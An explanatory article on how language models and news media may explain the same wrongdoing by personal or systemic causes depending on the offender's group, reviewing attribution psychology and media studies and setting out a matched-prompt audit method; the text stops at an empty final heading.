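# Asymmetric causal attribution in how AI systems explain wrongdoing by different groups

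## What does it mean to explain the same wrong differently for different groups?

Causal attribution means assigning a cause to an act or outcome. Someone explaining why a man stole or lied can cite his greed or poor judgment, or can cite his circumstances, such as a threat, a low wage or a failing institution. Social psychologists have studied how people choose between such causes since the 1950s, and communication scholars have studied how journalists do it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, also attribute causes when a user asks why somebody did wrong. An attribution asymmetry is a difference in the kinds of cause a speaker or model gives for the same act when only the group of the person who did it changes.

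Suppose a building inspector accepts $5,000 to approve a block of flats without visiting it. One invented explanation might read, "The inspector had signed the city's ethics code twice and knew the rules. He wanted a boat, and he took the money." Another might read, "The city has not raised inspectors' pay in nine years, and nobody has audited a permit since 2015. Builders there treat a payment as part of the price."

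Neither text is rude. If the facts hold, both would pass a fact-check and could come from the same court file. Citing the boat gives a personal explanation, which places the cause in the actor's character, motive, choice or ability. Citing the frozen pay and missing audits gives a systemic explanation, which places the cause in lasting social conditions such as institutions, poverty, discrimination or history. Someone who reads only the personal version will probably want the inspector dismissed, while someone who reads only the systemic version may hardly think about the inspector, who does not appear in it.

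Suppose a model gives the boat as the reason when the inspector belongs to one ethnic group or party, and the frozen pay when he belongs to another. Each answer looks fine by itself, and the difference shows only when someone compares them. This is why researchers use matched pairs, which are two prompts that are identical except for the group named.

### Person, environment and control

Fritz Heider, the psychologist who founded this line of research, wrote in 1958 that people feel the result of an action depends on "factors within the person and factors within the environment". Weiner (1985), in *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, quotes this distinction as the root of the field. Heider also described how observers get from a cause to a judgment of responsibility. In the summary by Alicke (2000), they consider whether the person had any association with the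 event, brought it about, could have foreseen it, and intended it, and last whether anything in the circumstances excuses him. A colleague at the next desk has only an association with the bribe. For the inspector himself, observers work through all five questions and consider pay, custom and pressure at the last one.

Bernard Weiner thought that dividing causes only into internal and external was too coarse. He worked mostly on success and failure at tasks such as exams, where low aptitude and low effort are both internal causes, but the student can control only effort. He therefore sorted causes along three dimensions: locus (whether the cause lies inside or outside the actor), stability (whether it lasts or fluctuates) and controllability (whether the actor can change it at will). When researchers asked participants to rate or sort causes, statistical analysis recovered roughly these dimensions,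 though the studies dealt mostly with exams, sport, loneliness and marital conflict, and hardly at all with crime.

The extra dimensions matter in the bribe example. Wanting a boat is an internal cause that the inspector could have resisted. A gambling addiction is also internal, but most people would say he had less control over it. If a model explains one inspector's conduct by greed and another's by addiction, both explanations are personal, so a study that only counted "personal" against "not personal" would record no difference.

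A systemic explanation can improve people's view of one wrongdoer while worsening their view of the group. People expect stable causes to keep producing the same result, and systemic causes are often stable. In parole research that Weiner cites, offenders looked like a worse risk when officials attributed the crime to a psychopathic personality than when they attributed it to temporary unemployment. Similarly, someone who accepts frozen pay and missing audits as the explanation may think better of this inspector but expect bribes from everyone else in the department. If the explanation is an ethnic group's history or poverty, people may come to expect the same wrongdoing from the whole group.

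Weiner also warns that people can classify the same cause differently. One person sees luck as chance, while another sees it as a trait of lucky people. The same presumably goes for poverty, which some readers see as a circumstance and others as the result of a person's choices.

Weiner at first treated control and responsibility as synonyms, and only in 1995 made perceived control the main reason people hold someone responsible, as Yao (2023) recounts in a psychology dissertation. Emotion and action follow from this judgment, so observers feel anger and help less if they think a person in need could have controlled the cause of the trouble, and otherwise feel pity and help more. Reisenzein (2014) notes that 39 studies with nearly 8,000 participants had tested this chain by 2004 and mostly supported it. But the studies concern willingness to help people in trouble, and punishing people who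 take bribes could work somewhat differently.

### The path to blame

Weiner was unsure how to treat intention. It clearly matters, since it separates murder from manslaughter, but he set it aside because he thought it describes an action and not a cause. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) makes intention central. Its path model starts when an observer notices that an event has broken a norm. The observer then asks whether an agent (a person or a group) caused it. If not, the observer may feel angry or sad but has nobody to blame. If so, the observer asks whether the agent acted intentionally, and the next step depends on the answer.

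If an act is intentional, the observer judges blame by the agent's reasons. Good reasons minimize blame and bad ones maximize it. If the act is unintentional, the observer asks whether the agent should have prevented the event (obligation) and whether the agent could have (capacity, which includes both foreseeing the event and being able to stop it).

The inspector took the envelope on purpose, so how much he is blamed depends on his reasons. Wanting a boat is a worse reason than needing to pay for his daughter's operation would be. The city's managers did not intend the bribe, so any blame for them has to rest on their having had a duty to audit permits and the ability to do it. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) discuss this in an earlier chapter, *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, as vicarious blame, the kind that falls on parents for their children or on managers for accidents at work. They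 cite findings that people hold those higher in a hierarchy to stronger obligations and blame them more when things go wrong.

A systemic explanation can therefore move blame up to city hall rather than remove it. Whether it does seems to depend on whether the text names an agent, as "The mayor's office stopped the audits" does. Under the path model, a reader who saw only "Decades of underinvestment eroded oversight" would have no one to blame, because that sentence names no agent. Most coding schemes would classify both sentences as the same kind of cause.

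The 2012 chapter also distinguishes three ways people explain intentional acts: by the agent's reasons, by the background to those reasons (personality, culture, context), and by whatever enabled the agent to succeed. In the bribe example, the boat is a reason, low pay and local custom are background, and the lack of audits is an enabling factor. These categories don't match Heider's division between person and situation, because a greedy character and a corrupt culture both count as background. The systemic text about the inspector never mentions what he was after. Since blame for an intentional act depends on the agent's reasons, that omission may reduce his blame more than the mention of his pay does.

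### Why cause, responsibility and blame must stay apart

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) defines responsibility and blame in ways that suit the study of language models. Responsibility is the extent to which an agent is accountable for an event, given the agent's causal role, control, and mitigating factors such as coercion. Blame is the further judgment that the agent deserves moral criticism after considering any justifications and excuses. An agent must have helped cause an event to be responsible for it, but causing it is not enough, and a responsible agent may still deserve no blame. Yu and colleagues asked 32 language models 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame. The models' answers only partly agreed with human judgments, and larger models agreed more. The constructed scenarios used random names and genders, so the study examines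 how models assign blame in general, not whether they assign it differently by group.

People seem to distinguish between control, responsibility and blame, at least when judging illness. In *Attributions for Serious Illness*, Mantler, Schellenberg and Page (2003) asked 222 undergraduates to judge a man with AIDS or lung cancer on scales from 4 to 28. The average ratings were 14.68 for his control over the illness, 12.80 for his responsibility and 10.25 for blame, the order the theory predicts. This is limited evidence about bribery, because the case was an illness and an earlier experiment they cite found equal ratings of blame and responsibility for criminal offences.

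Malle and colleagues would drop the word "responsibility". In the 2012 chapter they call it "a hopelessly equivocal concept", because researchers have used it to mean causation, foreknowledge, intention, duty and blame. That is a fair criticism of the questionnaires, but it is hard to do without a word for responsibility as distinct from blame. Mantler and colleagues imagine a police officer who shoots a man after a car chase. Two observers may agree on how responsible the officer is for the death but disagree on blame, if one of them believes that systemic racism in the force lay behind the shooting.

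The systemic cause in that example makes the officer look worse, contrary to the common assumption that systemic explanations lessen blame. Mitigation, meaning wording that lessens blame by adding context, excuse or sympathy, often accompanies systemic explanations, but a researcher has to measure it separately from the type of cause.

Malle and colleagues distinguish judgments of wrongness, which concern the action, from judgments of blame, which concern the person. A model could therefore condemn bribery in identical words for both inspectors and still make one of them seem much more culpable.

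Researchers disagree about whether people assign blame before or after they judge cause and intention. In the path model, blame comes after. Alicke, as Mantler and colleagues describe his view, thinks observers often decide unconsciously that someone is to blame, based on attitudes they already hold, and then look for evidence to fit. If he is right, the cause people cite for a disliked group's misdeeds is partly a result of blame. Malle and colleagues also allow for motivated reasoning, so the disagreement is about how much of it there is and at what stage it occurs.

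### Systemic causes are not just any situation

Psychologists often use "situational" for every cause outside the actor, including causes with as little in common as a threat, an order from a superior, a long shift, bad luck and the legacy of colonial rule. Of these, systemic causes are those that are both social and lasting. The term "situational explanation" is clearer when limited to the actor's immediate circumstances, such as provocation, stress or orders.

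A third account of the bribe might be that the developer followed the inspector to his car after a fourteen-hour shift and threatened to have him fired. This excuses the inspector a good deal, but it doesn't implicate any institution or give a reason to expect his colleagues to take bribes. Classifying both this threat and frozen pay as "external causes" therefore hides the difference between excusing one man and criticizing a city.

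Immediate circumstances also differ in how much they excuse. In *Asymmetrical Attributions for Approach Versus Avoidance Behavior*, Greitemeyer and Weiner told participants about a teaching assistant who was asked to commit a transgression and either promised a reward or threatened with punishment. Participants held the assistant more responsible for giving in to the reward than to the threat. A bribe is a reward, so an explanation that mentions only the $5,000 offer probably excuses the inspector less than one that mentions the threat, although both explanations cite external causes.

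Explanations that appeal to culture are hard to classify. "Bribes are normal where he comes from" describes a lasting social condition, so it is systemic by the definition. But it attributes the bribery to the inspector's group more than to any institution, and many readers would take it as an insult.

### The same ideas in the study of news

Communication scholars reached similar ideas by studying texts. According to *Framing* (Entman, 1993), to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ..." in order to promote a certain interpretation. A frame can do up to four things: define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgment and suggest a remedy. Entman's example is the Cold War frame in American news, in which civil wars abroad were the problem, communist rebels were the cause, atheistic aggression was the moral wrong and support for the other side was the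 remedy.

The two texts about the inspector come apart on all four.

| Function of the frame | Personal explanation | Systemic explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | An inspector broke the rules | A department sells permits |
| Cause | He wanted a boat | Frozen pay, no audits, local custom |
| Moral judgment | He betrayed his office | The city neglected its duties |
| Remedy | Dismissal or prosecution | Better pay, regular audits |

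Neither text states a judgment or a remedy, so readers tend to supply ones that fit the cause the text gives. Entman puts as much weight on what a frame leaves out as on what it includes, though he adds that finding a frame in a text does not prove it influenced anyone.

His remarks on objectivity largely apply to chatbots too. A reporter can follow the rules of balance and scatter a few opposing facts through a story, yet still leave one frame dominant. A chatbot does the same if it writes three paragraphs on the inspector's greed and then adds that "low pay may also have played a part". A researcher who checked only whether the answer mentioned a systemic cause would miss the imbalance.

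The political scientist Shanto Iyengar distinguished episodic news frames, which present an issue through a single case or event, from thematic frames, which present it through trends and conditions. FrameWorks Institute's *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017) compares them to a telephoto and a wide-angle lens. In *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, Iyengar (1996) argues that television's reliance on episodes leads viewers to attribute national problems to individuals. The distinction only partly matches the one between personal and systemic explanations. An episodic profile of one inspector can focus on his pay, and a thematic article on corruption can blame the national character.

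Iyengar's earlier article, *How Citizens Think about National Issues*, separates responsibility for causing a problem from responsibility for treating it. The distinction is useful when different people bear the two responsibilities. For example, someone can believe that the inspector alone caused the bribe and that the city must now bring back the audits.

Some newsrooms have turned these ideas into checks. A checklist from Resolve Philly (2022), a Philadelphia journalism organisation, follows Entman's four functions. It has reporters ask whether a text hides systemic causes behind personal responsibility, and whether it unjustly supports or discounts "the acts of some groups over others". The second question closely matches attribution asymmetry. The first covers only one kind of error, since a text can also hide a person's choice behind systemic causes.

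### What the asymmetry is not

A pair of answers can show an attribution asymmetry without showing better-known kinds of bias, the most obvious of which is hostile language. Both texts about the inspector are polite, so a filter for slurs or insults would flag neither. Counting favourable and unfavourable words would not help much more. Entman criticised that method in 1993 because it treats every such word as equally prominent and misses how the words relate to each other.

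Explaining the same wrong differently for different groups is distinct from holding a stereotype about who offends. Asked which of two inspectors from different groups is more likely to have taken a bribe, a model may guess evenly between them. Once the user says that both did it, the model may still explain one bribe by greed and the other by low pay. A model could also have a skewed idea of who takes bribes and yet explain every bribe in the same way.

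Political opinion is harder to separate from asymmetric attribution, because views about crime and corruption are partly views about causes. Attributing all corruption to weak institutions is a political position, and so is attributing it all to individual choice, but neither is asymmetric if every group gets the same explanation. A model can also decline to give opinions on policing or immigration and still include more context when explaining some groups' crimes than others'. Uneven answers are not always unfair, since the explanations should differ if, for example, one city froze its inspectors' pay and the other did not.

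A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it written by people explaining each other's behavior. These writers tended to attribute wrongdoing by outsiders to character and wrongdoing by members of their own group to circumstances, a pattern psychologists call the ultimate attribution error. Post-training then shapes how the model answers users, through example answers and ratings that reward some answers over others. It may include neutrality training, which aims to make the model treat political sides or social groups alike.

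## How do people and news media explain wrongdoing by different groups?

Psychologists call people's tendency to overrate character and underrate circumstances when explaining what others do the "fundamental attribution error". In 1979, the psychologist Thomas Pettigrew argued that people do this more when a wrongdoer belongs to another group (an out-group) than when the wrongdoer belongs to their own (the in-group). He called this the "ultimate attribution error".

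The theory also covers good deeds, for which the pattern reverses. Suppose the building inspector belongs to a group the observer dislikes and turns down the $5,000. Pettigrew listed four ways to explain this away. The observer can treat him as an exception ("he isn't like the rest of them"), credit luck or a special advantage ("his family has money"), credit unusual effort ("he has something to prove"), or credit the situation ("there was an auditor in the building"). Each lets the observer keep thinking badly of the group.

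Pettigrew had little data and relied on three earlier studies. In one, *Ethnocentrism and Causal Attribution in a South Indian Context* (Taylor and Jaggi, 1974), Hindus in India explained desirable and undesirable acts by Hindus and by Muslims. They gave internal causes for a Hindu's good acts and external causes for his bad ones, and did the opposite for Muslims. The theory predicts this pattern, but because all the participants were Hindu, the study couldn't show whether Muslims would favor their own group in the same way.

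Pettigrew also drew on an experiment reported in *Differential Social Perception and Attribution of Intergroup Violence* (Duncan, 1976). White undergraduates watched a videotape of one man giving another an ambiguous shove, which they believed was happening live in another room. Duncan varied the race of both men. Participants called the shove more violent when a Black man gave it. They also tended to attribute it to the man himself if he was Black and to the situation if he was white.

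Duncan's participants therefore disagreed about what had happened as well as why. Someone who sees a violent attack will probably attribute it to the attacker's violent character, so part of the difference in explanation may come from the difference in perception. The same could happen with a language model if the prompt is vague ("the inspector accepted a gift"), but it is less likely if the prompt states the wrongdoing ("the inspector took a bribe").

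### What survived later tests

Miles Hewstone reviewed 19 studies in 1990 and found limited support for Pettigrew's theory. People gave fewer internal explanations for bad acts, and more for good ones, when the actor belonged to their own group. They were more likely to blame an out-group's failures on lack of ability and to explain away its successes. They also preferred explanations of group differences that favored their own group. The evidence was weaker for Pettigrew's finer categories, such as the four ways of dismissing a good deed.

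Hunter, Stringer and Watson (1991) showed Catholic and Protestant students news footage of violence by each side in Northern Ireland and asked them to explain it. Students tended to attribute the other side's violence to the attackers' character and their own side's to circumstances. Catholic and Protestant students explained the same clip differently, which is good evidence that the observer's group matters. A difference between the two clips would mean little on its own, because they showed different events.

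The effect is sometimes asymmetrical. Islam and Hewstone (1993), in *Intergroup Attributions and Affective Consequences in Majority and Minority Groups*, asked Muslims and Hindus in Bangladesh, where Muslims are the majority, to explain good and bad acts and rate whether each cause was internal, whether it would last, whether other people could control it and how widely it applied. Both groups explained their own members' conduct charitably, but only the Muslims also explained the other group's conduct harshly. Research with Hindus and Muslims in India and Pakistan has also given the theory mixed support, finding that people favoured their own group more than they disparaged the other.

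If a model explains one inspector's wrongdoing more kindly than the other's in a matched pair of prompts, it may be lenient towards the first inspector's group or severe towards the second's. Only a third prompt that names no group could help tell which.

Contact between groups may also weaken the effect. In *Ingroup Bias, Intergroup Contact and the Attribution of Blame for Riots*, Ruback and Singh (2007) found that Hindu students who had more contact with Muslims assigned less blame to offenders, and that Hindus in mixed neighbourhoods were less likely to blame the Muslim community. These are correlations, and people who already blame Muslims less may be more willing to live next to them.

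### When both groups share the bias

Pettigrew's theory predicts that Black and white observers will disagree about a Black wrongdoer. *Racial and behavioral cues in Black and White children's perceptions* (Sagar and Schofield, 1980) found a case where they agreed. In that study, 40 Black and 40 white sixth-grade boys rated a variety of ambiguously aggressive acts, and both groups rated the acts as meaner and more threatening when the figure committing them was Black.

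A stereotype that both groups had absorbed from the same society can explain why Black boys judged Black figures more severely, whereas in-group loyalty cannot. But when the boys rated the figures' personal characteristics, they relied mostly on how each individual behaved rather than on the stereotype. The study measured how threatening an act seemed and did not ask why somebody did it.

Professionals whose job includes writing explanations of wrongdoing are a closer parallel to a chatbot. In *Racial Disparities in Official Assessments of Juvenile Offenders* (1998), George Bridges and Sara Steen examined 233 reports that American probation officers had written about young offenders. The officers more often attributed Black youths' offences to bad attitudes and personality, and white youths' offences to their surroundings. These differences helped explain why the officers rated Black youths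 as more likely to reoffend, and helped explain their sentence recommendations, even after Bridges and Steen adjusted for legally relevant features of the case and the offender.

An officer may have known things about a youth that statistical adjustments miss, so the reports are weaker evidence of bias than an experiment would be. Still, the link between the perceived cause of a crime and the sentence fits other research. According to studies cited in *Not That Important Why You Did It*, a University of Chicago paper, people who attribute a crime to internal causes blame the offender more, punish more severely and expect less from rehabilitation.

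### Two killings in 1991

On November 1, 1991, Gang Lu, a Chinese physics graduate at the University of Iowa who had lost a competition for an academic award, shot five people dead and then killed himself. Two weeks later, a dismissed American postal worker killed his former supervisor and several others. *Culture and Cause* (Morris and Peng, 1994) compared newspaper coverage of these crimes and found that English-language papers leaned towards personal explanations and Chinese-language papers towards situational ones.

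The psychology textbook published by Lumen Learning gives examples from the coverage of Lu. The *New York Times* wrote of a "sinister edge to Mr. Lu's character". The *World Journal*, a Chinese-language paper, argued that the tragedy reflected a lack of religion in Chinese culture. Under Morris and Peng's approach, the *World Journal*'s explanation is external. But it hardly excuses Lu, and the paper criticises far more people than the *Times* does.

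Morris and Peng also gave American and Chinese physics graduate students lists of possible causes and asked how important each had been. The Americans gave personal causes more weight than the Chinese. The Americans also favoured personal causes more for the Chinese killer than for the American one, as Pettigrew's theory predicts. The Chinese students showed no such difference, and Morris and Peng concluded that a collectivist culture had made these students attend to circumstances for both killers.

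Lien, Chu and colleagues (2006) pointed out a problem with this conclusion in *Do Chinese commit neither fundamental attribution error nor ultimate attribution error?* The two killers differed in much more than nationality. The postal worker had lost his job, his supervisor had mocked him, his colleagues disliked the management too, and other postal workers had attacked their bosses. The student had missed out on a prize. Anyone might therefore find more to say about circumstances in the postal worker's case.

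Lien and colleagues therefore rewrote the stories so that each killer could be Taiwanese or American. They gave each of 88 students in Taiwan one of the four versions, and the students rated 9 personal and 19 situational causes from 1 (not a cause) to 7 (the most important cause).

| Version of the story | Personal causes | Situational causes |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese student | 4.71 | 4.04 |
| American student | 4.40 | 3.47 |
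| Taiwanese postal worker | 3.69 | 3.81 |
| American postal worker | 3.52 | 3.76 |

The choice of story changed the personal ratings by almost a point, while the killer's nationality made no significant difference. If the researchers had used only the original pair, the Taiwanese student and the American postal worker, they would have concluded that Taiwanese people judge their own countrymen more harshly. The other pair would have led them to the opposite conclusion. Nationality did affect the situational ratings, which were higher for Taiwanese killers (3.92 against 3.61 on average). This may reflect in-group sympathy, or participants may have thought about the strain of living abroad, since both stories take place in the United States.

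The table also shows that people who give more weight to one kind of cause don't necessarily give less to the other. The Taiwanese student got the highest average on both scales. A study that used a single scale from "personal" to "situational" would miss this and place him somewhere in the middle.

Lien and colleagues then ran a better-controlled test of group loyalty, using Taiwan's presidential election of 2000. They asked 24 supporters and 20 non-supporters of James Soong to rate, from 0 to 100, the reasons he had lost. Non-supporters rated his personal failings at 69 and his circumstances at 40, while supporters rated them at 58 and 50. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly for Lien Chan, another losing candidate, whom neither group backed. So the gap appeared only when one group was loyal to the candidate. Losing an election isn't wrongdoing, but the comparison with a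 second candidate makes this one of the more convincing demonstrations of the effect.

Other newspaper comparisons support Morris and Peng only in part, and explanations seem to depend on the subject as well as the country. *News reporting in the West and the East* (Nagaoka, 2004) compared the *New York Times* with Japan's *Yomiuri Shimbun*. The American paper gave more personal explanations for crimes by adults, but the two did not differ on youth crime or media scandals. *Explaining Real-Life Events* (Lee, Hallahan and Herzog, 1996) found that Hong Kong papers gave fewer personal explanations than American ones, with a smaller gap in editorials than on the sports pages.

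### Mass shootings and terrorist attacks

Much of the research on how news media explain violence by different groups concerns mass shootings in the United States. Duxbury, Frizzell and Lindsay (2018), in *Mental Illness, the Media, and the Moral Politics of Mass Violence*, collected 433 news documents about 219 shootings from 2013 to 2015. They coded the causes given in the coverage, then examined the language around those causes.

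Frizzell, Lindsay and Duxbury summarize their own research for general readers in *Race of mass shooters influences how the media cover their crimes*. They report that 33% of articles about white shooters mentioned mental illness, compared with 26% for Latino shooters and 2% for Black shooters. They also write that white shooters were nearly 95% more likely than Black shooters to have their crimes attributed to mental illness, a figure that the press repeated. That figure seems inconsistent with the percentages of articles, since 33% is about sixteen times 2%. Based on those percentages, the odds that an article mentioned mental illness were roughly 96% lower for Black shooters than for white shooters, so the 95% probably describes this difference in odds.

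The articles that did mention mental illness were also more sympathetic to white shooters than to Black ones. Grabmeier (2018), in *White mass shooters receive sympathetic media treatment*, a university press release, says that 78% of the white shooters in these articles came across as victims of society, for example because of stress or childhood abuse. For Black shooters the figure was 17%. Frizzell and colleagues say that this 17% was a single article, which implies that only about six articles about Black shooters mentioned mental illness. That is too few to say much about how journalists write about mentally ill Black shooters, though it underlines how rarely they mention mental illness in such cases.

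Duxbury and colleagues' main example compares two men who murdered their families. News coverage described Josh Boren, who was white, as a "teddy bear" who had snapped when his wife filed for divorce. Coverage of David Conley, who was Black, focused on his record of domestic violence and drug possession. Both men had a history of domestic violence. But the cases differ in ways other than race, because Boren was a former police officer who killed himself after the murders, and Conley killed more people. Duxbury and colleagues found that coverage of murder-suicides generally mentions mental illness more often. Their statistical analysis controls for suicide and the number of victims, so it is better evidence than the example.

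Coverage of minority shooters did mention systemic causes, but without much sympathy. When journalists described a shooting as gang violence, which they did almost only for minority shooters, they wrote about the attackers' criminal records, the danger to the public and the problems of the community. A researcher who counted "problems of the community" as mitigation would mistake these articles for sympathetic ones.

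*Husband, father, coward, killer* (2022) used a larger sample and found a less clear pattern. It defines a mass shooting more broadly, as one in which gunfire hits at least four people, and so includes many family and gang shootings that other researchers leave out. The database covers 2,170 shootings from 2013 to 2019. The analysis covers 794 of them, after excluding the nearly 60% with no information about the shooter's race and some others.

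White shooters got more sympathetic language. After controlling for factors such as the number of victims and domestic violence, the odds that coverage mentioned mental health were about five times as high for white shooters as for Black shooters, and the odds that it used family words such as "father" or "son" were about three times as high. But the odds of negative words such as "coward" and "twisted" were also more than twice as high for white shooters. Journalists described white shooters more overall, and coverage had no descriptive words for the shooter in 23% of the shootings by Black men, compared with 9% of those by white men.

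This complicates the idea that the media excuse white shooters and condemn Black ones. Some of the difference in sympathy comes from a difference in attention, since longer profiles tend to contain more excuses. But attention may not explain all of it, because the gap for mental health was about twice as large as the gap for negative words.

*How Perpetrator Identity (Sometimes) Influences Media Framing Attacks as "Terrorism" or "Mental Illness"* (Betus, Kearns and Lemieux, 2020) tested the popular belief that the news calls Muslim attackers "terrorists" and white attackers "mentally ill". The study started with all 136 attacks in the United States from 2006 to 2015 that an academic database classes as terrorism. As the researchers explain in an article for the politics site Good Authority, 36 of these got no coverage in their sources, which left 3,541 articles on 100 attacks.

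News coverage only partly matched the belief that the media call Muslim attackers terrorists and white attackers mentally ill. The odds that an article referred to terrorism were about five times as high if the attacker was Muslim, after controlling for deaths, membership of a group and known mental illness. References to mental illness did not differ significantly between white and non-white attackers. An earlier comparison of four famous attacks had found both differences, but the one in references to mental illness may have come from the choice of cases.

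Betus and colleagues found no racial difference in talk of mental illness, while the studies of mass shootings found a large one. Differences in what they studied and how may explain this. Betus and colleagues compared white attackers with everyone else, whereas the large gap in the other studies is between white and Black shooters. Terrorists also usually have a political motive for journalists to write about. And Betus and colleagues controlled for whether the attacker had a known or suspected mental illness, a control the mass-shooting researchers don't mention. If more of the white shooters had a diagnosis on record, some of the racial gap in that coverage would be accurate reporting. But diagnosis is uneven by race, as Duxbury and colleagues note, so controlling for known illness could also hide some bias.

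Betus and colleagues searched the articles for key terms, so they measured whether an article mentioned mental illness, not whether it gave mental illness as the cause. A sentence saying that police had ruled out mental illness would presumably count.

Most of the differences in this coverage are between kinds of personal explanation. Mental illness, a violent character and a terrorist's ideology all place the cause in the attacker. They differ in how much control he seems to have had and in whether they implicate anyone else, as ideology does by casting suspicion on people who share his religion. The same label can also be harsh in one context and sympathetic in another. Morris and Peng counted lasting psychological problems as a personal cause, and so as part of the American papers' harsher style, but in research on mass shootings the same kind of label tends to go with sympathy.

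### Where the comparison with models breaks down

The ultimate attribution error depends on which group the observer belongs to. The Catholic and Protestant students in Northern Ireland, for example, gave opposite explanations for the same footage. A language model has no religion, race or party of its own, and it learned from text written by both sides. The human research therefore doesn't show which side a model will favour, unless the user assigns it one by asking it to answer as a Catholic or a Protestant.

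The model might reproduce the loyalties of whichever group wrote more of its training text. English-language text about a conflict in South Asia or the Middle East may come disproportionately from one side or from outsiders. Training text also includes press habits, such as long profiles of white shooters and reports of police killings that leave out who fired. If an asymmetry comes from the training text, the model is more like the boys in Sagar and Schofield's experiment than Pettigrew's loyal group members, because it can absorb a stereotype without belonging to a group.

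Averages over text may also mislead in the way that Morris and Peng's two murders did. Suppose news reports about one city's corrupt inspectors accurately mention their low pay. A model could learn to associate low pay with that city's main ethnic group, then wrongly cite it to explain corruption by a well-paid inspector from the same group in another city.

Post-training could push in a different direction. Developers and the people who rate answers may prefer explanations that avoid criticising minorities. A model trained on those preferences might attribute a minority offender's wrongdoing to history and poverty but a majority offender's to greed, which would be the reverse of what Bridges and Steen found in probation reports. Raters also belong to groups, so a model could learn in-group bias from their preferences.

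An asymmetry in a finished chatbot could come from the text the model was trained on or from the examples and ratings that developers used in post-training. Testing the finished chatbot alone isn't enough to tell which, but comparing the model before and after post-training would help. If the gap is already there before post-training, it probably came from the text. If it appears or changes direction afterwards, the examples and ratings are the more likely source.

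## How can the asymmetry be detected in a model's answers?

An audit for attribution asymmetry starts with matched pairs of prompts. The auditor samples several answers to each prompt and splits them into causal statements. Coders then label each statement as personal, situational or systemic, and note whom the answer holds responsible and what mitigation it offers. Finally, the auditor compares the results within each pair. A mistake at any step can create a false difference or hide a real one.

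### Writing the pairs

The safest way to create a matched pair is to write the story first and add the group last. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to build 1,298 pairs about misconduct by men and women. Language models drafted each story with placeholders for the aggressor and the victim, and other models checked the drafts for realism, severity and hints of gender. The researchers filled in the gender only after a final human screening. In one pair, the narrator runs a small apiary with a partner and has spent the money for the bees' winter sugar on something else. One version begins "I am a woman" and the other "I am a man".

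These two prompts also differ in the partner's gender, since the woman has a boyfriend and the man has a girlfriend. A harsher answer to the man could reflect a view about men who do wrong or a view about wrongs done to women. Si and colleagues avoid this problem in their pairs about public disputes, where the other person has no stated gender. In the building inspector example, the developer who pays the $5,000 should likewise belong to the same group in both versions, or have no stated group.

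The prompt should also specify the facts that blame depends on, such as intention, foresight and duty, as Yu and colleagues do in their constructed scenarios. If a prompt leaves these facts open, the model may assume different ones for each group. An auditor may want to observe this, but should decide in advance whether to do so.

Real events can also make a pair of prompts hard to compare. If the prompt names a city with a famous bribery scandal, one version may be partly true and the other false. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models analyse violations of international law by different countries, set every scenario in the future and used invented place names such as "Eastville" so that neither version would match a real war.

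The prompt also has to signal the group, usually with a label or a name. Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, used both, as in "Wei, a Chinese, won a national math competition", with five male and five female names for each group. A name alone reads more naturally than a label, but it may also suggest an age, a social class or a religion, and the model may not connect it with the intended group. Using ten names helps average out the quirks of any one name.

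A label states the group unambiguously, but few people would write "a Black building inspector took a bribe" unless they thought his race mattered, so the label may push the model towards an answer about race. An auditor can test one version with labels and another with names. If a gap appears only with labels, the model may be reacting to the mention of race, or it may not have picked up the group from the names.

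Two answers to nearly the same prompt will differ somewhat whatever the group, so an audit needs control pairs. Abboud and colleagues used pairs that swapped fictional countries, such as Estrygon and Barataria, and pairs that swapped real countries without a salient recent conflict, such as France and Germany. Using both is sensible because a model has no associations with Estrygon and so may write about invented countries in an unusually uniform way, whereas it has some associations with France and Germany.

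As a further check, Abboud and colleagues kept the same countries and reworded only the prompt's opening sentence. One of their scores measured, from 0 to 3, how unevenly a model argued in the two answers. It averaged 1.18 for countries in conflict or political tension, 1.00 for the control pairs and 0.94 for the reworded prompts. Most of the 1.18 therefore looks like ordinary variation, though it would look like strong evidence of bias without the other two averages for comparison.

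### From answers to counts

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so relying on one answer per prompt can mislead. But repeating a prompt soon adds little new information. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 language models medical cases and ran each case ten times. Depending on the question, the median model gave its most common rating in 63% to 84% of the runs. Ten answers like these carry much less information than answers from ten different people, so they based their main statistical claims on averages for each model.

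An auditor who can collect 200 answers about each group would learn more from 40 cases with five answers each than from two cases with 100 each. Similarly, Abboud and colleagues estimate uncertainty by resampling whole scenarios, because pairs built from the same scenario tend to resemble each other.

The next step is to count the causal statements of each type in an answer. Suppose a model writes: "The inspector wanted a boat. The developer had threatened to have him fired. The city had frozen pay for nine years. Nobody had audited a permit since 2015. Still, he knew the rules." The first sentence gives a personal cause, the second a situational one, and the third and fourth systemic ones. The last gives no cause, though it limits how far the others excuse him. Two of the four causal statements are therefore systemic.

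Even this simple example requires rules for counting causes. If the model had written "frozen pay and missing audits" in one sentence, a coder might count one cause or two. The auditor should set such rules before seeing any results. Replacing the group's name with a blank before coding also helps, because coders then can't favour a group.

Counting causes misses much of the asymmetry. Han (2026), in *Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations*, examines answers for four features: where the model places the causes, whom it holds responsible, whom it gives the benefit of the doubt, and whether it treats a complaint as reasonable. The last feature matters if, for example, tenants protest about the bribe and the model calls one group's protest understandable and another's excessive.

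Si and colleagues instead count condemning and sympathetic words, rate how serious the answer makes the problem sound, estimate how much of the text sympathises or lectures, and record whether it puts all the blame on the person who did wrong. None of these measures covers the type of cause the answer gives, so an audit needs to record that as well.

Sometimes a model explains one group's wrongdoing and refuses to discuss the other's. Abboud and colleagues count this as unequal treatment, and do the same when a model rejects the scenario as factually wrong for only one of the two countries. If the model refuses both, they count no difference. They also report scores without the one-sided pairs, because these account for much of the gap in some models.

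Suppose a model answers all five requests to explain wrongdoing by an inspector from group A but only two of five about one from group B. Counting the three refusals as answers with no systemic causes would make the model look harsh toward group B when it had only declined to answer. Dropping them would hide that people asking about group B usually get no explanation. The auditor should report the refusal rates separately, as 0% and 60%, and then compare the explanations the model did give.

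### What a gap of 25 points would show

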